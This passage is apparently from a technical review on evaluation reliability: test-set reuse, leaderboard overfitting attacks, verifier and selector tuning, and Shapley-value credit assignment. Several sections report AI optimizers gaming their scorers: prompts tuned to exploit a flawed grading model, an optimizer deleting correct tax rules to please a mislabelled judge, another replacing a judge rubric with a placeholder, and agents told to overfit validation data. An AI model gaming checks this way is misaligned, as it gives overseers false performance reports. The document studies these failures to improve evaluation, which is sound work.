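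Agents based on Claude Opus worked on eight machine learning problems, on topics including census data, images, sentiment in film reviews and language modelling. On each problem, an agent called the explorer repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received its validation score, but never saw the validation examples. Whenever the explorer set a new record, another agent read its logs and summarized the strategy under a limit of 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only the summary, the training data and some starter code. One 63-token summary for CIFAR-10 listed little more than the type of network, the widths of its layers and a few training settings.

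With summaries of either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records. Reproducers given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did contain useful information. For the language model, performance held up with summaries as short as 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, when the summaries lost details such as the batch size.

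The reproducer's score counted as a "match" even if it was up to 5% worse in relative terms. At 94% accuracy, that is 4.7 points, so the test could miss a modest optimism gap. The formal guarantee is looser still. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary is about 19 points, and it covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. More direct evidence comes from the explorer's scores on validation data and on separate holdout data, which stayed close together on all eight problems.

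In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores, or slightly better, on all eight problems when judged on holdout data. The explorer apparently did not need exact scores, which supports the first premise of the Ladder explanation.

One-bit feedback also gives a useful bound on the error in the validation scores of the explorer's own models. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so at most C(49, 6), or about 14 million, yes/no patterns can lead to the seventh. Applying the union bound to these patterns, with 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 points for the first. A sharper calculation, which accounts for the lower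 variance of accuracies far from 50%, gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification problems. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers then tried to make the explanation fail by showing explorers the validation examples and labels and telling them to maximize the validation score "at all costs". On some problems they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 examples to 200. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms, mostly because the explorers had trained on the validation data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries could not match any of these 38 records, or 6 of the other 64.

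A failed reproduction can therefore expose gross overfitting. But the experiment was an easy test of the method, because the reproducers had no validation examples to train on and would have fallen short even with perfect instructions. It is weaker evidence about whether the method can catch a prompt or program that fits its tuning tasks slightly too well.

All these guarantees assume that the agents have no other information about the validation data. A model that memorized some of the data during pretraining has information that didn't come through the short summary or the one-bit feedback. Bertran and colleagues think memorization is unlikely, because the explorers needed many attempts to improve and the reproducers did worse with very short summaries.

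### When there are many ways to be best

The fourth premise of the Ladder explanation, that a single score decides which system is best, is often false. Many benchmarks report results for several tasks, and users care about those tasks to different degrees. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when users can weight the criteria as they like.

Suppose a leaderboard reveals a score only if it sets a record, and developers submit three systems in turn. The first gets 90% on mathematics and 10% on coding, the second gets 60% on both, and the third gets 10% on mathematics and 90% on coding. If the leaderboard weights the two subjects equally, the systems score 50%, 60% and 50%, so the third system's result stays hidden. If users can choose the weights, the third system is the best for anyone who cares mostly about coding. To serve those users, the leaderboard must reveal the third system's result,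 and its developer can use that information.

With more criteria, many more systems can rank first under some weighting of those criteria. In one of Allouah and Duchi's constructions, 36 criteria are enough for each of 4,095 random predictors to take the lead by a clear margin under some weighting. Each time a predictor takes the lead, an attacker learns of its chance error and can exploit it by combining the lucky predictors, as in the voting attack.

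In the worst case, the number of test tasks the leaderboard needs depends on the number of criteria. For k submissions and a fixed level of accuracy, it grows as ln k if the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of ln k, it grows as √k, the same rate as for answering every adaptive query. Between these two cases, the number of tasks needed for adaptive testing rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Naming only the winner, without scores, does not avoid the √k growth. Limiting users to one criterion at a time helps a great deal, because the number of criteria must then be roughly proportional to k before the requirement grows this fast.

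Allouah and Duchi used their router attack to compare two kinds of leaderboard on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. With *scalar feedback*, the leaderboard publishes a router's overall score only when it sets a record. With *Pareto feedback*, it publishes a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all of them and better on one. A "false winner" is a final router, built by majority vote, that ranks first against the real models on the reused examples but not on held-out ones.

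| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Score gap, Pareto / scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto / scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |
| Average | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95% / 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the best published score and the best held-out score. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials. The combined router did not rank first on the held-out examples in any trial.

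Some of each gap comes from chance differences between the reused and held-out examples rather than from the attack. For a fixed system with an accuracy near 50%, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 7.1 points on LiveBench in one trial in ten, and more than 1.9 points on HELM Lite equally often. The scalar gaps on those two benchmarks are almost exactly this large, so they may contain very little overfitting. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence, since both attacks used the same routers and splits. Pareto feedback added between 2.5 and 8.5 points.

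On HELM Lite, the Pareto leaderboard published results for about 13,000 random routers per trial, while the scalar leaderboard published almost none. Random routers rarely beat the best real model overall, but they often offered a new trade-off between tasks. Ignoring small improvements, as the second premise requires, did not fully solve the problem. When the HELM Capabilities leaderboard required an improvement of more than half a point under some weighting, the attack produced false winners in 67% of trials with Pareto feedback and in 8% with scalar feedback.

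Almost all the submissions in these attacks were random, and none was an attempt to build a better system. Allouah and Duchi conclude that rich feedback creates a vulnerability, but leave open how often it affects ordinary development.

### What carries over to tuned harnesses

The evidence suggesting that reusing a test set does little harm comes mostly from classifiers that were tested on thousands of examples and whose developers saw only the scores. Several of the assumptions behind that evidence fail when a harness optimizer has only a few dozen tasks, reads complete records of every attempt, and writes long prompts and programs in response.

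The most obvious difference is the size of the test set. Agentic Harness Engineering and Meta-Harness both tune on 89 tasks. With so few tasks, even the score of a system fixed in advance has a 95% margin of error of 14 points under Hoeffding's inequality. If Bertran and colleagues had run their one-bit experiment on 89 tasks, the margin for the seventh record would have been 35 points instead of 4.7. The true gap could still be small, but these bounds are too loose to establish that with 89 tasks.

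The Ladder premises hold only in part. A loop that keeps a new harness only when it beats the old one uses the test set much as Blum and Hardt describe. But with 89 tasks and an accuracy near 70%, a score has a standard error of about 5 points, so a loop that ignored small improvements would reject most useful changes. The third premise clearly fails when the proposer reads why an attempt failed, because it can then learn as much about the tasks from a rejected harness as from a successful one.

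The prompt optimizer GEPA also departs from the fourth premise. It favours candidates that score best on individual validation tasks, so each task acts as a separate criterion. Allouah and Duchi's theorem does not apply directly, because its criteria are averages over many examples, while GEPA's are results on single tasks. Still, a candidate with a poor average can be kept because it got lucky on one task. This luck could lead GEPA to a worse prompt, but it would not inflate the reported scores, which come from a separate test set.

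The short-description premise may hold even for a long harness, because it depends on how much a capable reader would need to be told to rebuild the gain, which can be far less than the length of the code. In the damaged-database example, the main lesson was to check what the task asks for instead of a convenient proxy. That lesson fits in one sentence and could help on many other tasks. A list of file paths and expected values cannot be shortened this way. The premise also requires that the reader know nothing about the test tasks, which is doubtful when the reader is a language model trained after the benchmark became public.

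The similarity between candidates probably still helps, but only partly, because about half of the noise in Hu and Tang's experiments was specific to each rewritten prompt. Open-ended answers, like a large number of categories, protect against an attacker who guesses blindly and sees only scores, but much less against a proposer that can read the tasks and records.

Real improvements are also easier to find when the harness is still weak. Lin and colleagues started from an almost bare harness, so early edits could bring gains well above the noise. As the harness improves and the remaining gains shrink, chance has more influence on which edits are chosen.

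Researchers could apply the reproduction test to harnesses. A fresh agent would receive the starting harness and a short summary of the changes, but no tasks or records, and try to rebuild the tuned version. If the rebuilt harness scored much lower on the tuning tasks, part of the original gain might depend on details of those tasks, or the summary might have left out something useful. Running both harnesses on fresh tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because a useful detail would still give the original an advantage. With 89 tasks, however, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so a single comparison would reveal only a large loss.

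## When the verifier and the selector are tuned as well

Tuning a prompt changes the answers a system produces, while tuning the verifier or selector changes which of those answers it returns. The verifier and selector don't have access to the correct answers when the system runs, so both make mistakes, and tuning can make those mistakes more common in the final output.

Wahi separates three processes that can do this. A selector can concentrate on the errors of a fixed scorer, a prompt can adapt to a fixed scorer, and a scorer and prompt can adapt to each other. The first two can happen without labels. The third often involves labels, because a developer needs them to find the scorer's errors. If those labels come from the test set, test feedback leaks into the system.

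### Selection with a fixed scorer

Wahi calculates the effect of best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring attempt, in a small example with five possible outputs. The two outputs that the scorer likes most are poor, but together they make up only 4% of samples. The best output makes up 16% and comes third in the scorer's ranking. The chance that best-of-N returns output i is

F_i^N − F_(i−1)^N,

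where the outputs are in order of increasing score and F_i is the chance that a single sample is output i or one that scores lower. This gives the following averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Samples drawn | Scorer's rating of the chosen output | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight samples usually include the best output and usually miss the two overrated ones. A hundred samples almost always include an overrated one, and the selector picks it. In a second version, the scorer overrates the most common output instead, and drawing just two samples instead of one already lowers the true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

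*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between the highest scores of right answers and the highest scores of wrong ones. Right answers can lose even if they score higher on average. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. About one wrong answer in 160 scores above 5, compared with one right answer in 32,000. The paper also derives a warning sign of oversampling that uses only the scores, so a developer could limit the number of samples without needing labels. The method is designed for scorers that separate right and wrong answers reasonably well.

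A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers is least reliable on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets a task right 40% of the time, 13% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it gets the task right 5% of the time, 66% are wrong. A selector that keeps sampling until an answer passes needs the most attempts on hard tasks, so the answers accepted after many attempts are the least reliable. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found more false positives among tasks that had needed more attempts.

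### A prompt that adapts to the verifier

Now suppose the system generates one answer for each of 1,000 tasks and returns it only if this verifier accepts it. The model is right on 400 tasks. The verifier accepts those 400 answers and 60 of the 600 wrong ones, so it accepts 46% of all answers, and 87% of the accepted answers are right.

A tuner then searches for prompts that raise the acceptance rate and finds one that makes the model write more confidently and leave out expressions of doubt. The model is still right on 400 tasks, but 30% of its wrong answers now pass because they are more persuasive. The verifier accepts 580 answers, or 58%, and only 69% of those are right. The tuner records a 12-point improvement although the system has become less reliable.

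As with the production judge that favoured certain vocabulary, fresh tasks alone would not reveal the problem, because the acceptance rate would rise on them too.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) produced a similar effect with GEPA. In one of their tasks, a model must link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, and list every reason why a pair might be invalid. A grading model reads the whole response, so admitting a flaw can lower the score. One misleading response linked "deep" to "nowhere" through "in" and called both pairs valid.

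GEPA generally raised the flawed score and lowered the true one on held-out tasks, here and in two other settings with exploitable scorers. In these runs, the researchers told the optimizer to look for exploits because the models they used seemed reluctant to suggest them. The results therefore show that tuning can produce prompts that exploit a flawed scorer, but not how often ordinary tuning does so. When another model deleted the instructions that described the exploit, the true score rose and the flawed score fell. This repair works only if the prompt describes the exploit openly, and the researchers found that prompts occasionally encouraged it indirectly.

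Selection can make the effect of such a prompt worse because, as Wahi notes, the prompt makes an exploit more common among the samples and the selector then favours it. On a task that the model gets right 5% of the time, the more persuasive prompt raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 66% to 85%.

### Repairing the verifier with test labels

The developer notices the drop in reliability and uses the 200 test tasks to repair the verifier. The model is right on 80 of them, and the verifier accepts 36 of the 120 wrong answers. The developer uses the test labels to find those 36, then adds rules to the verifier's instructions until it rejects 24 of them and still accepts all 80 right answers. The verifier now accepts 92 answers, and 87% of them are right, the same share as before the prompt changed.

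Some of the new rules describe common errors, but others fit only these answers. Suppose the repaired verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers on the test tasks and 20% on fresh tasks. Then only 77% of the accepted answers are right on fresh tasks, and the optimism gap is 10 points.

The developer now goes back to tuning the prompt against the repaired verifier. The prompt tuner receives the verifier's decisions but no labels. Those decisions depend on the test labels, however, so the labels affect the verifier directly and the prompt indirectly.

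An auditor has to trace the test labels through both the prompt tuner and the verifier to find the leak, because neither looks contaminated on its own. The prompt tuner's logs contain no test labels, and the work on the verifier looks like routine calibration that did not use the test answers. Replacing the repaired verifier with a clean one before the final test would not remove the leak, because the prompt has already adapted to the repaired one.

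Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system in which a software bug reversed some labels in a contract-review task, so that an agreement without required tax clauses counted as compliant. The judge model then marked the agent wrong for reporting the omission, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Correct test labels could also influence a prompt through the judge and optimizer.

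The same field report has evidence that a repaired judge can overfit. A version of its code-quality judge tuned on 15 directories matched the reference labels on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories, including those 15. These figures imply that it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because people labelled the first 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the rest.

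A judge can agree more closely with the labels without being a better judge. In an early version of this loop, the optimizer replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken prompt.

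### Feedback from a judge with separate ancestry

Repeatedly repairing the verifier does not guarantee that its mistakes disappear. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a model and its evaluator can come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other.

*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in search agents that create their own training data. One model, the writer, produces questions and answers from source documents, and a second model, the solver, trains on them. The writer earns a reward when the solver's answers match its own only some of the time. If the writer gets an answer wrong, the solver can learn the error and repeat it on later questions from the same document, and their agreement then looks like success.

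Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the saved answers against the documents, without letting its verdicts affect training. In the first round, the writer and solver agreed on a wrong answer in fewer than 0.5% of the checked pairs. By the third round, the rate was 6.1% with a smaller Qwen model and 8.8% with a larger one.

To reduce this, the researchers used *cross-fitting*, a statistical method that keeps the data used to fit one part of a procedure out of the part that evaluates it. They split the documents into two groups and trained an extra solver on each. Each extra solver gave feedback only on questions from the other group, while the main solver still trained on both groups. False agreement in the third round fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. With cross-fitting rather than ordinary feedback, average accuracy on seven search benchmarks also rose from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model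 and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger.

Cross-fitting also changes which questions the writer produces later, which could account for part of the improvement. The researchers therefore tested different sources of feedback on the same 3,000 saved questions:

| Source of feedback | False agreement, smaller model | False agreement, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
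| Separate solvers, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solvers, questions split by document | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate judge did not help when it had learned from the same documents. Splitting the data by question helped only a little, because questions from one document could end up in both groups.

A developer could apply the same idea to verifiers. For coding tasks, they would split the labelled tasks by repository, tune one verifier on each half, and use each verifier to score prompts only on the other half. A prompt could not then gain score by matching labels its verifier had been tuned on. But Chen and colleagues trained model weights, so their results support this use only by analogy.

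Cross-fitted judges can still share errors from pretraining, and a persuasive style that fools one will probably fool the other. In the experiment, cross-fitting also raised the rate at which right answers went without credit because the writer's own answer was wrong, from 2.0% to 3.8% for the smaller model and from 2.5% to 4.1% for the larger. It needed 72% to 79% more computing time, although half as much extra training worked nearly as well on the saved questions. The audit could not settle about 14% of the pairs.

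For a tuned system, cross-fitting does not replace a separate test set. Labels from both halves still shape the final prompt.

### Verifiers that learn during the test

Some verifiers change while they are being tested, without using any labels. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, call their version Learning While Evaluating. The judge compares two responses to a question about an image and picks the better one. It uses a set of general instructions to write a prompt for each comparison. After each decision it criticizes its own reasoning, and after every four comparisons it revises the general instructions.

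The judge never sees the test labels, so this method cannot favour choices that happen to match them. But the score depends on the order of the test items, since each comparison affects how the judge handles later ones. Jwa and colleagues ran the method on 1,247 comparisons in three random orders. Accuracy was 71.3%, 74.6% and 77.6%, compared with 62.9% for a judge with a fixed prompt. These runs span 6.3 points, so the ordinary standard error for a test of that size, about 1.2 points, misses much of the uncertainty. On a second benchmark, the three runs averaged 79.9%, slightly below the fixed judge's 80.8%.

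A selective version updates the instructions only after the fixed judge gives different verdicts when the two responses swap places. Its accuracy was steadier on the first benchmark, staying between 67.4% and 68.0%, but still varied by 5 points on the second when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. It also cannot detect errors that the judge makes in both orders. On the first benchmark, the fixed judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 999 comparisons, and 340 of those verdicts were wrong.

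A score for such a judge measures its average performance while it learns, not how a new judge would handle its first case. That average is useful if the judge will also work through a long stream of cases in deployment. If a tuned system includes a learning verifier, the developer should reset the verifier before testing each configuration and use the same task orders for all of them. Otherwise, a later configuration might score higher only because the verifier had already learned from the test tasks.

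### What the selector may know

A reported score also depends on what information the selector has when it chooses an answer. There are four main cases:

| Information available | Example | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | Majority vote | Performance without a verifier |
| A learned score | Best-of-N with a judge model | Performance with that judge, including its errors |
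| Official unit tests | Return a program that passes | Performance when users have equally good tests |
| True labels | Return any right answer | Whether the sampler produced a right answer |

*Oracle selection* means using the true labels to choose among samples. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N. Oracle selection therefore gives the highest accuracy any selector could reach with the same samples.

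Official tests are a legitimate part of the task if users will have them too. A programmer may ask an agent to make a failing test pass, or give it a project with an existing test suite. A system may also write its own tests from the task description. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify each attempt exactly, so the deployed system can keep trying until one succeeds.

If a benchmark reserves its tests for grading, using them to choose an answer is oracle selection, and so is letting an agent revise its work until they pass. On Terminal-Bench, for example, a harness allowed to run the official tests is solving an easier problem than one that isn't.

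*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the official check. If c of n attempts pass, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. In the counting problem, three of the eight attempts were right. Pass@1 is therefore 37.5%, pass@2 is 64% and pass@8 is 100%, even though majority vote returned the wrong answer. Pass@k measures what the sampler can produce, including right answers that a real selector would lose. It describes a deployed system only if the same check is available there.

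*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests are also imperfect because they can miss edge cases. If the selector and the grader use the same tests, a wrong program that passes them will count as a success. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, avoid this by showing the selector 30 of each programming task's 100 tests and keeping the other 70 hidden for grading. On one task, all ten programs passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, but none passed every hidden test.

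Repeated attempts make such errors more likely. If a verifier independently has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, it has a 65% chance of accepting at least one out of ten. Cho and Sun's selector therefore compares each program's visible score with those of high-scoring wrong programs from other tasks. It combines the evidence over successive attempts and returns a program only when the combined evidence is strong enough. Cho and Sun tuned the selector on two groups of tasks, both separate from the tasks used for the reported results. One group supplied the wrong programs, and the other helped choose which of them to use for comparison.

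In that third group, at least one of the ten programs was correct on 148 of 178 tasks, so oracle selection would score 83%. A simple rule that stopped when the visible score was high and stable returned a correct program on 134 tasks and a wrong one on 11. Cho and Sun's selector, set to limit false releases to 10%, returned a correct program on 114 tasks, no wrong ones, and no answer on the other 64. Only 30 tasks had no correct program, so zero errors on them is still compatible with a true false-release rate of nearly 10%.

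## Why a joint gain is hard to divide among the components

Suppose a developer gives a system a new prompt and has it take a majority vote over several attempts instead of answering once. Accuracy rises from 50% to 62%. To find out which change deserves the credit, the developer tests all four combinations:

| | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 50% | 54% |
| New prompt | 48% | 62% |

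If the developer changes the prompt first, accuracy falls by 2 points, and voting then adds 14. If voting comes first, it adds 4 points and the new prompt adds 8. The same prompt is therefore worth −2 or +8 points, depending on the order. The difference between those two values is the *interaction* between the changes:

62 − 54 − 48 + 50 = 10 points.

If the interaction were zero, each change would add the same amount whichever came first. Here, most of the 12-point gain appears only when the system has both changes. For example, the new prompt might make the model's wrong answers more varied, which doesn't help a single attempt but splits the wrong votes among more answers.

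### Ablations and ladders

An *ablation* removes one part from the finished system, so it measures how much that part contributes when added last. In the example, removing the prompt lowers the score by 8 points and removing voting lowers it by 14. These drops add up to 22 points, although the total gain is only 12.

*Veritas* (2026), a harness that writes verifiers for agent tasks, is a more extreme case. On a dialogue benchmark, it scored 0.787 for agreement with the correct verdicts, against 0.563 for a plain coding agent. Removing each of its three mechanisms separately lowered the score to 0.250, 0.472 and 0.726. Those losses add up to 0.913, about four times the total gain. The most damaging removal left the system far worse than the plain agent. Two of the mechanisms supply evidence and domain rules, and the remaining one turns them into correct verdicts. Without it, the agent wrote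 more checks and rejected more correct work.

Two parts can also fix the same failures, in which case removing either one alone may not reduce the gain, but removing both would eliminate it.

Some researchers build the system up one part at a time instead. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a harness for agents that work with images, adds tools, text memory and image memory in that order, and treats the gain from each step as the new mechanism's marginal value. These values add up to the total gain, but adding the mechanisms in a different order could have given each one a different value.

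### What Shapley values answer

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff, averages a part's contribution over every possible order. With two parts there are only two orders. The prompt's value is (−2 + 8)/2 = 3 points, and voting's is (4 + 14)/2 = 9 points, which together make up the gain of 12. For n parts, the value of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

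Here v(S) is the score when the system has only the parts in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Shapley values divide a gain among components when there is no reason to prefer one order of adding them, but they do not predict the effect of any particular change. The new prompt's Shapley value is 3 points, yet adding it to the old system lowers the score by 2 points, and removing it from the new system lowers the score by 8. A developer who cannot use voting should therefore keep the old prompt, even though the new prompt's Shapley value is positive.

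A component's Shapley value can reveal little about what it would contribute on its own. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model solved 67.0% of the bugs with one attempt each, and 76.4% when a selector chose among eight attempts. Without a selector, eight attempts would do about as well as one, and a selector can't help when there is only one attempt. The entire 9.4-point gain therefore comes from the interaction between repeated sampling and selection. The Shapley calculation credits each with 4.7 points, though neither would raise the score alone.

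The values also depend on the default version of each part, because a system always needs some prompt and some sampler, so "without" a part means "with the default version". Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, calculated Shapley values for an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Each module ran either on a small default model, Llama 3 8B, or on the model under test. A stronger default would probably have left a smaller gain to divide among the modules.

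Four components with two versions each make 16 combinations, and every further component doubles the number. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) runs a chosen set of eight combinations for four components, half of the 16 possible. This design separates each component's average effect from the pairwise interactions, but it does not separate some of those interactions from one another.

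### How noisy the credit is

An interaction is much harder to measure than a single score because it combines the chance errors of four scores. On 200 tasks, each score in the developer's example has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If those errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 7.0 points, and the 95% interval around the 10-point interaction runs from −4 to 24. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 5.0 points and the interval runs from 0 to 20. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take between 1,200 and 2,500 tasks, depending on the correlation.

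The Shapley values have half the interaction's standard error. Even so, the 200 tasks cannot distinguish the prompt's 3 points from zero.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions. Scoring gave partial credit for overlap with the right answer. The Shapley value was +17.7 points for tool use and −2.9 for planning. Liu also reports that some components helped in one combination and hurt in another.

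Much of that finer detail may be noise. When Liu repeated selected combinations with ten random seeds, scores typically varied by 3 to 5 points between seeds. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 6.7 points in the first run but by an average of 1.8 over the ten seeds, a drop that could be due to chance. The combination of planning, tool use, structured reasoning and reflection fell from third place in the first run to the lowest average of the eleven combinations listed. The larger effects replicated better. Tool use alone still scored 5.6 points higher than the system with all five components.

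### Do tuned parts fit each other?

Joint tuning favours combinations whose parts work well together, so we might expect it to produce strong interactions. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* found that the best prompt can depend on the number of samples, and explains why with a simple example. Prompt A answers one question correctly on 40% of attempts and another on 90%, while prompt B succeeds on 62% of attempts at both. With single attempts, A is better, averaging 65% against 62%. But voting helps only on questions that most attempts get right, so with a vote over ten attempts, A's average falls to 63% and B's rises to 77%. Replacing A with B therefore lowers accuracy by 3 points without voting but raises it by 14 points with voting.

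The paper then compares joint tuning, which chooses the prompt and the number of attempts together, with two-stage tuning, which first picks the best prompt for single attempts and then tunes the number. On six tasks, two of them synthetic, joint tuning did up to 25% better on a reward that subtracts a penalty for computation. Two-stage tuning was competitive on only one task. For the real datasets, the researchers tuned on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, so luck on the tuning questions cannot explain the advantage there.

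*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Unlike the systems considered so far, it tunes the model's weights as well as the harness, using small trainable additions called LoRA adapters. In each of three rounds, it revises the harness and then trains the model on successful runs with that harness.

Afterwards, the researchers paired each version of the harness with each version of the model and tested the pairs on 114 held-out tasks from API-Bank, a benchmark of calls to software services. The final pair solved 77.2%, compared with 69.3% for the original pair. The final harness averaged 71.9% with earlier models, and the final model averaged 71.1% with earlier harnesses. The researchers conclude that matched pairs are more compatible.

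But every mismatched pair in those averages contains an older part, so we would expect these pairs to do worse even if the parts did not interact. If we use the two averages as stand-ins for the scores with only one part changed, the interaction is 77.2 − 71.9 − 71.1 + 69.3 = 3.5 points, or four tasks out of 114, which is well within chance error.

The researchers also repeated the tuning with either the harness changes or the model training switched off. The resulting scores after three rounds, for the smaller of their two models, allow a direct calculation:

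| | ToolHop (multi-step tool use) | SearchQA (questions requiring search) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tuned | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Harness only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Model only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Both | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Shapley value of the harness | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Shapley value of the model training | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Interaction | −3.1 | +0.3 |

The harness receives nearly two thirds of the credit on both benchmarks, and neither benchmark shows a clear positive interaction between the two kinds of tuning. On ToolHop their effects seem to overlap slightly, although a difference of six tasks out of 195 could easily be due to chance.

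The two experiments also measure different things. Swapping finished parts shows how much the final system relies on each one. Repeating the tuning without a part shows how much that part adds once the others have been tuned to work without it. A finished system can need its verifier even if the verifier adds little, because tuning without it might have found a prompt that worked just as well.

### Ablating a lucky winner

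Leakage adds bias to the scores, which so far have contained only noise. In the earlier example, the developer's 240 configurations all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the winner scores almost 70% on the 200 test tasks by luck. To find out why it scores so well, the developer changes one part at a time and looks at the scores on the same tasks. There are 12 such variants: 4 with a different prompt, 3 with a different sampler setting, 2 with a different verifier and 3 with a different selector.

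If the errors are independent, the variants average about 60%. The changes therefore appear to lower the score by 9.7 points on average, though none has a real effect. No variant can beat the winner, because all 12 were on the original list and the winner is the one that scored highest. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so roughly half of these spurious losses would be significant in a conventional test.

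Each of the four parts now seems to be worth 9.7 points, which adds up to about 39, although the winner leads the average configuration by only 9.7. The parts appear to interact strongly, as if they worked only in this exact combination. The winner's luck does depend on the exact combination, because it comes from that combination's answers to these 200 tasks.

When the errors are correlated, the false losses are smaller, but they can make some parts look more important than others. A new selector returns the same answer as the old one on most tasks, so that variant keeps most of the winner's luck. A new prompt changes every attempt, so that variant keeps less of it. Suppose that neither part has any effect, that the winner's score is 6 points too high by luck, and that the selector variant keeps 90% of this luck while the prompt variant keeps half. The apparent losses are then 0.6 points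 for the selector and 3 for the prompt, which makes the prompt look five times as important.

Shapley values divide up luck along with real gains. Suppose the 62% in the first example was the highest score among several joint configurations and includes 4 points of luck, while the other three scores are accurate. Without the luck, the prompt's Shapley value is 1 point instead of 3, voting's is 7 instead of 9, and the interaction is 6 instead of 10. The luck therefore adds half of its 4 points to each component's value and all 4 to the interaction.

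An ablation table in *VeriTrace* (2026), which presents an agent that writes research reports, shows how hard this problem can be to recognize. Removing four mechanisms one at a time lowered the readability score by 1.62, 1.26, 1.51 and 1.70 points, and removing everything in the full ablation lowered it by 1.51. This pattern would appear if no mechanism affected readability and the complete system's score happened to be 1.5 points too high, but it would also appear if each mechanism depended on all the others. The paper averages three runs of the complete system, which reduces the noise from the model's randomness but would not remove any fit to these particular questions.

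A tuning loop that keeps an edit only when the score rises has the same problem, because removing the edit later and rerunning the same tasks largely repeats the comparison that selected it.

Ablations therefore need fresh data, and the developer must run both the winner and its variants on it. In the example, all 13 configurations would then average 60%, and the apparent losses would average zero. But with 200 fresh tasks and a correlation of 0.5, each difference would still have a standard error of 3.5 points, so one of the 12 changes may well look important by chance. If the developer then adopts a variant because it scored higher, its final score must come from other tasks.

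### A search gain that came from the prompt

Even an unbiased comparison can make the wrong component seem responsible for a gain if the two systems differ in more ways than their names suggest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited such a comparison in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, using DisasterBench, a disaster-response planning benchmark. Each task requires a plan that combines some of 26 tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, and passes results from one step to the next. A plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches an expert-approved reference.

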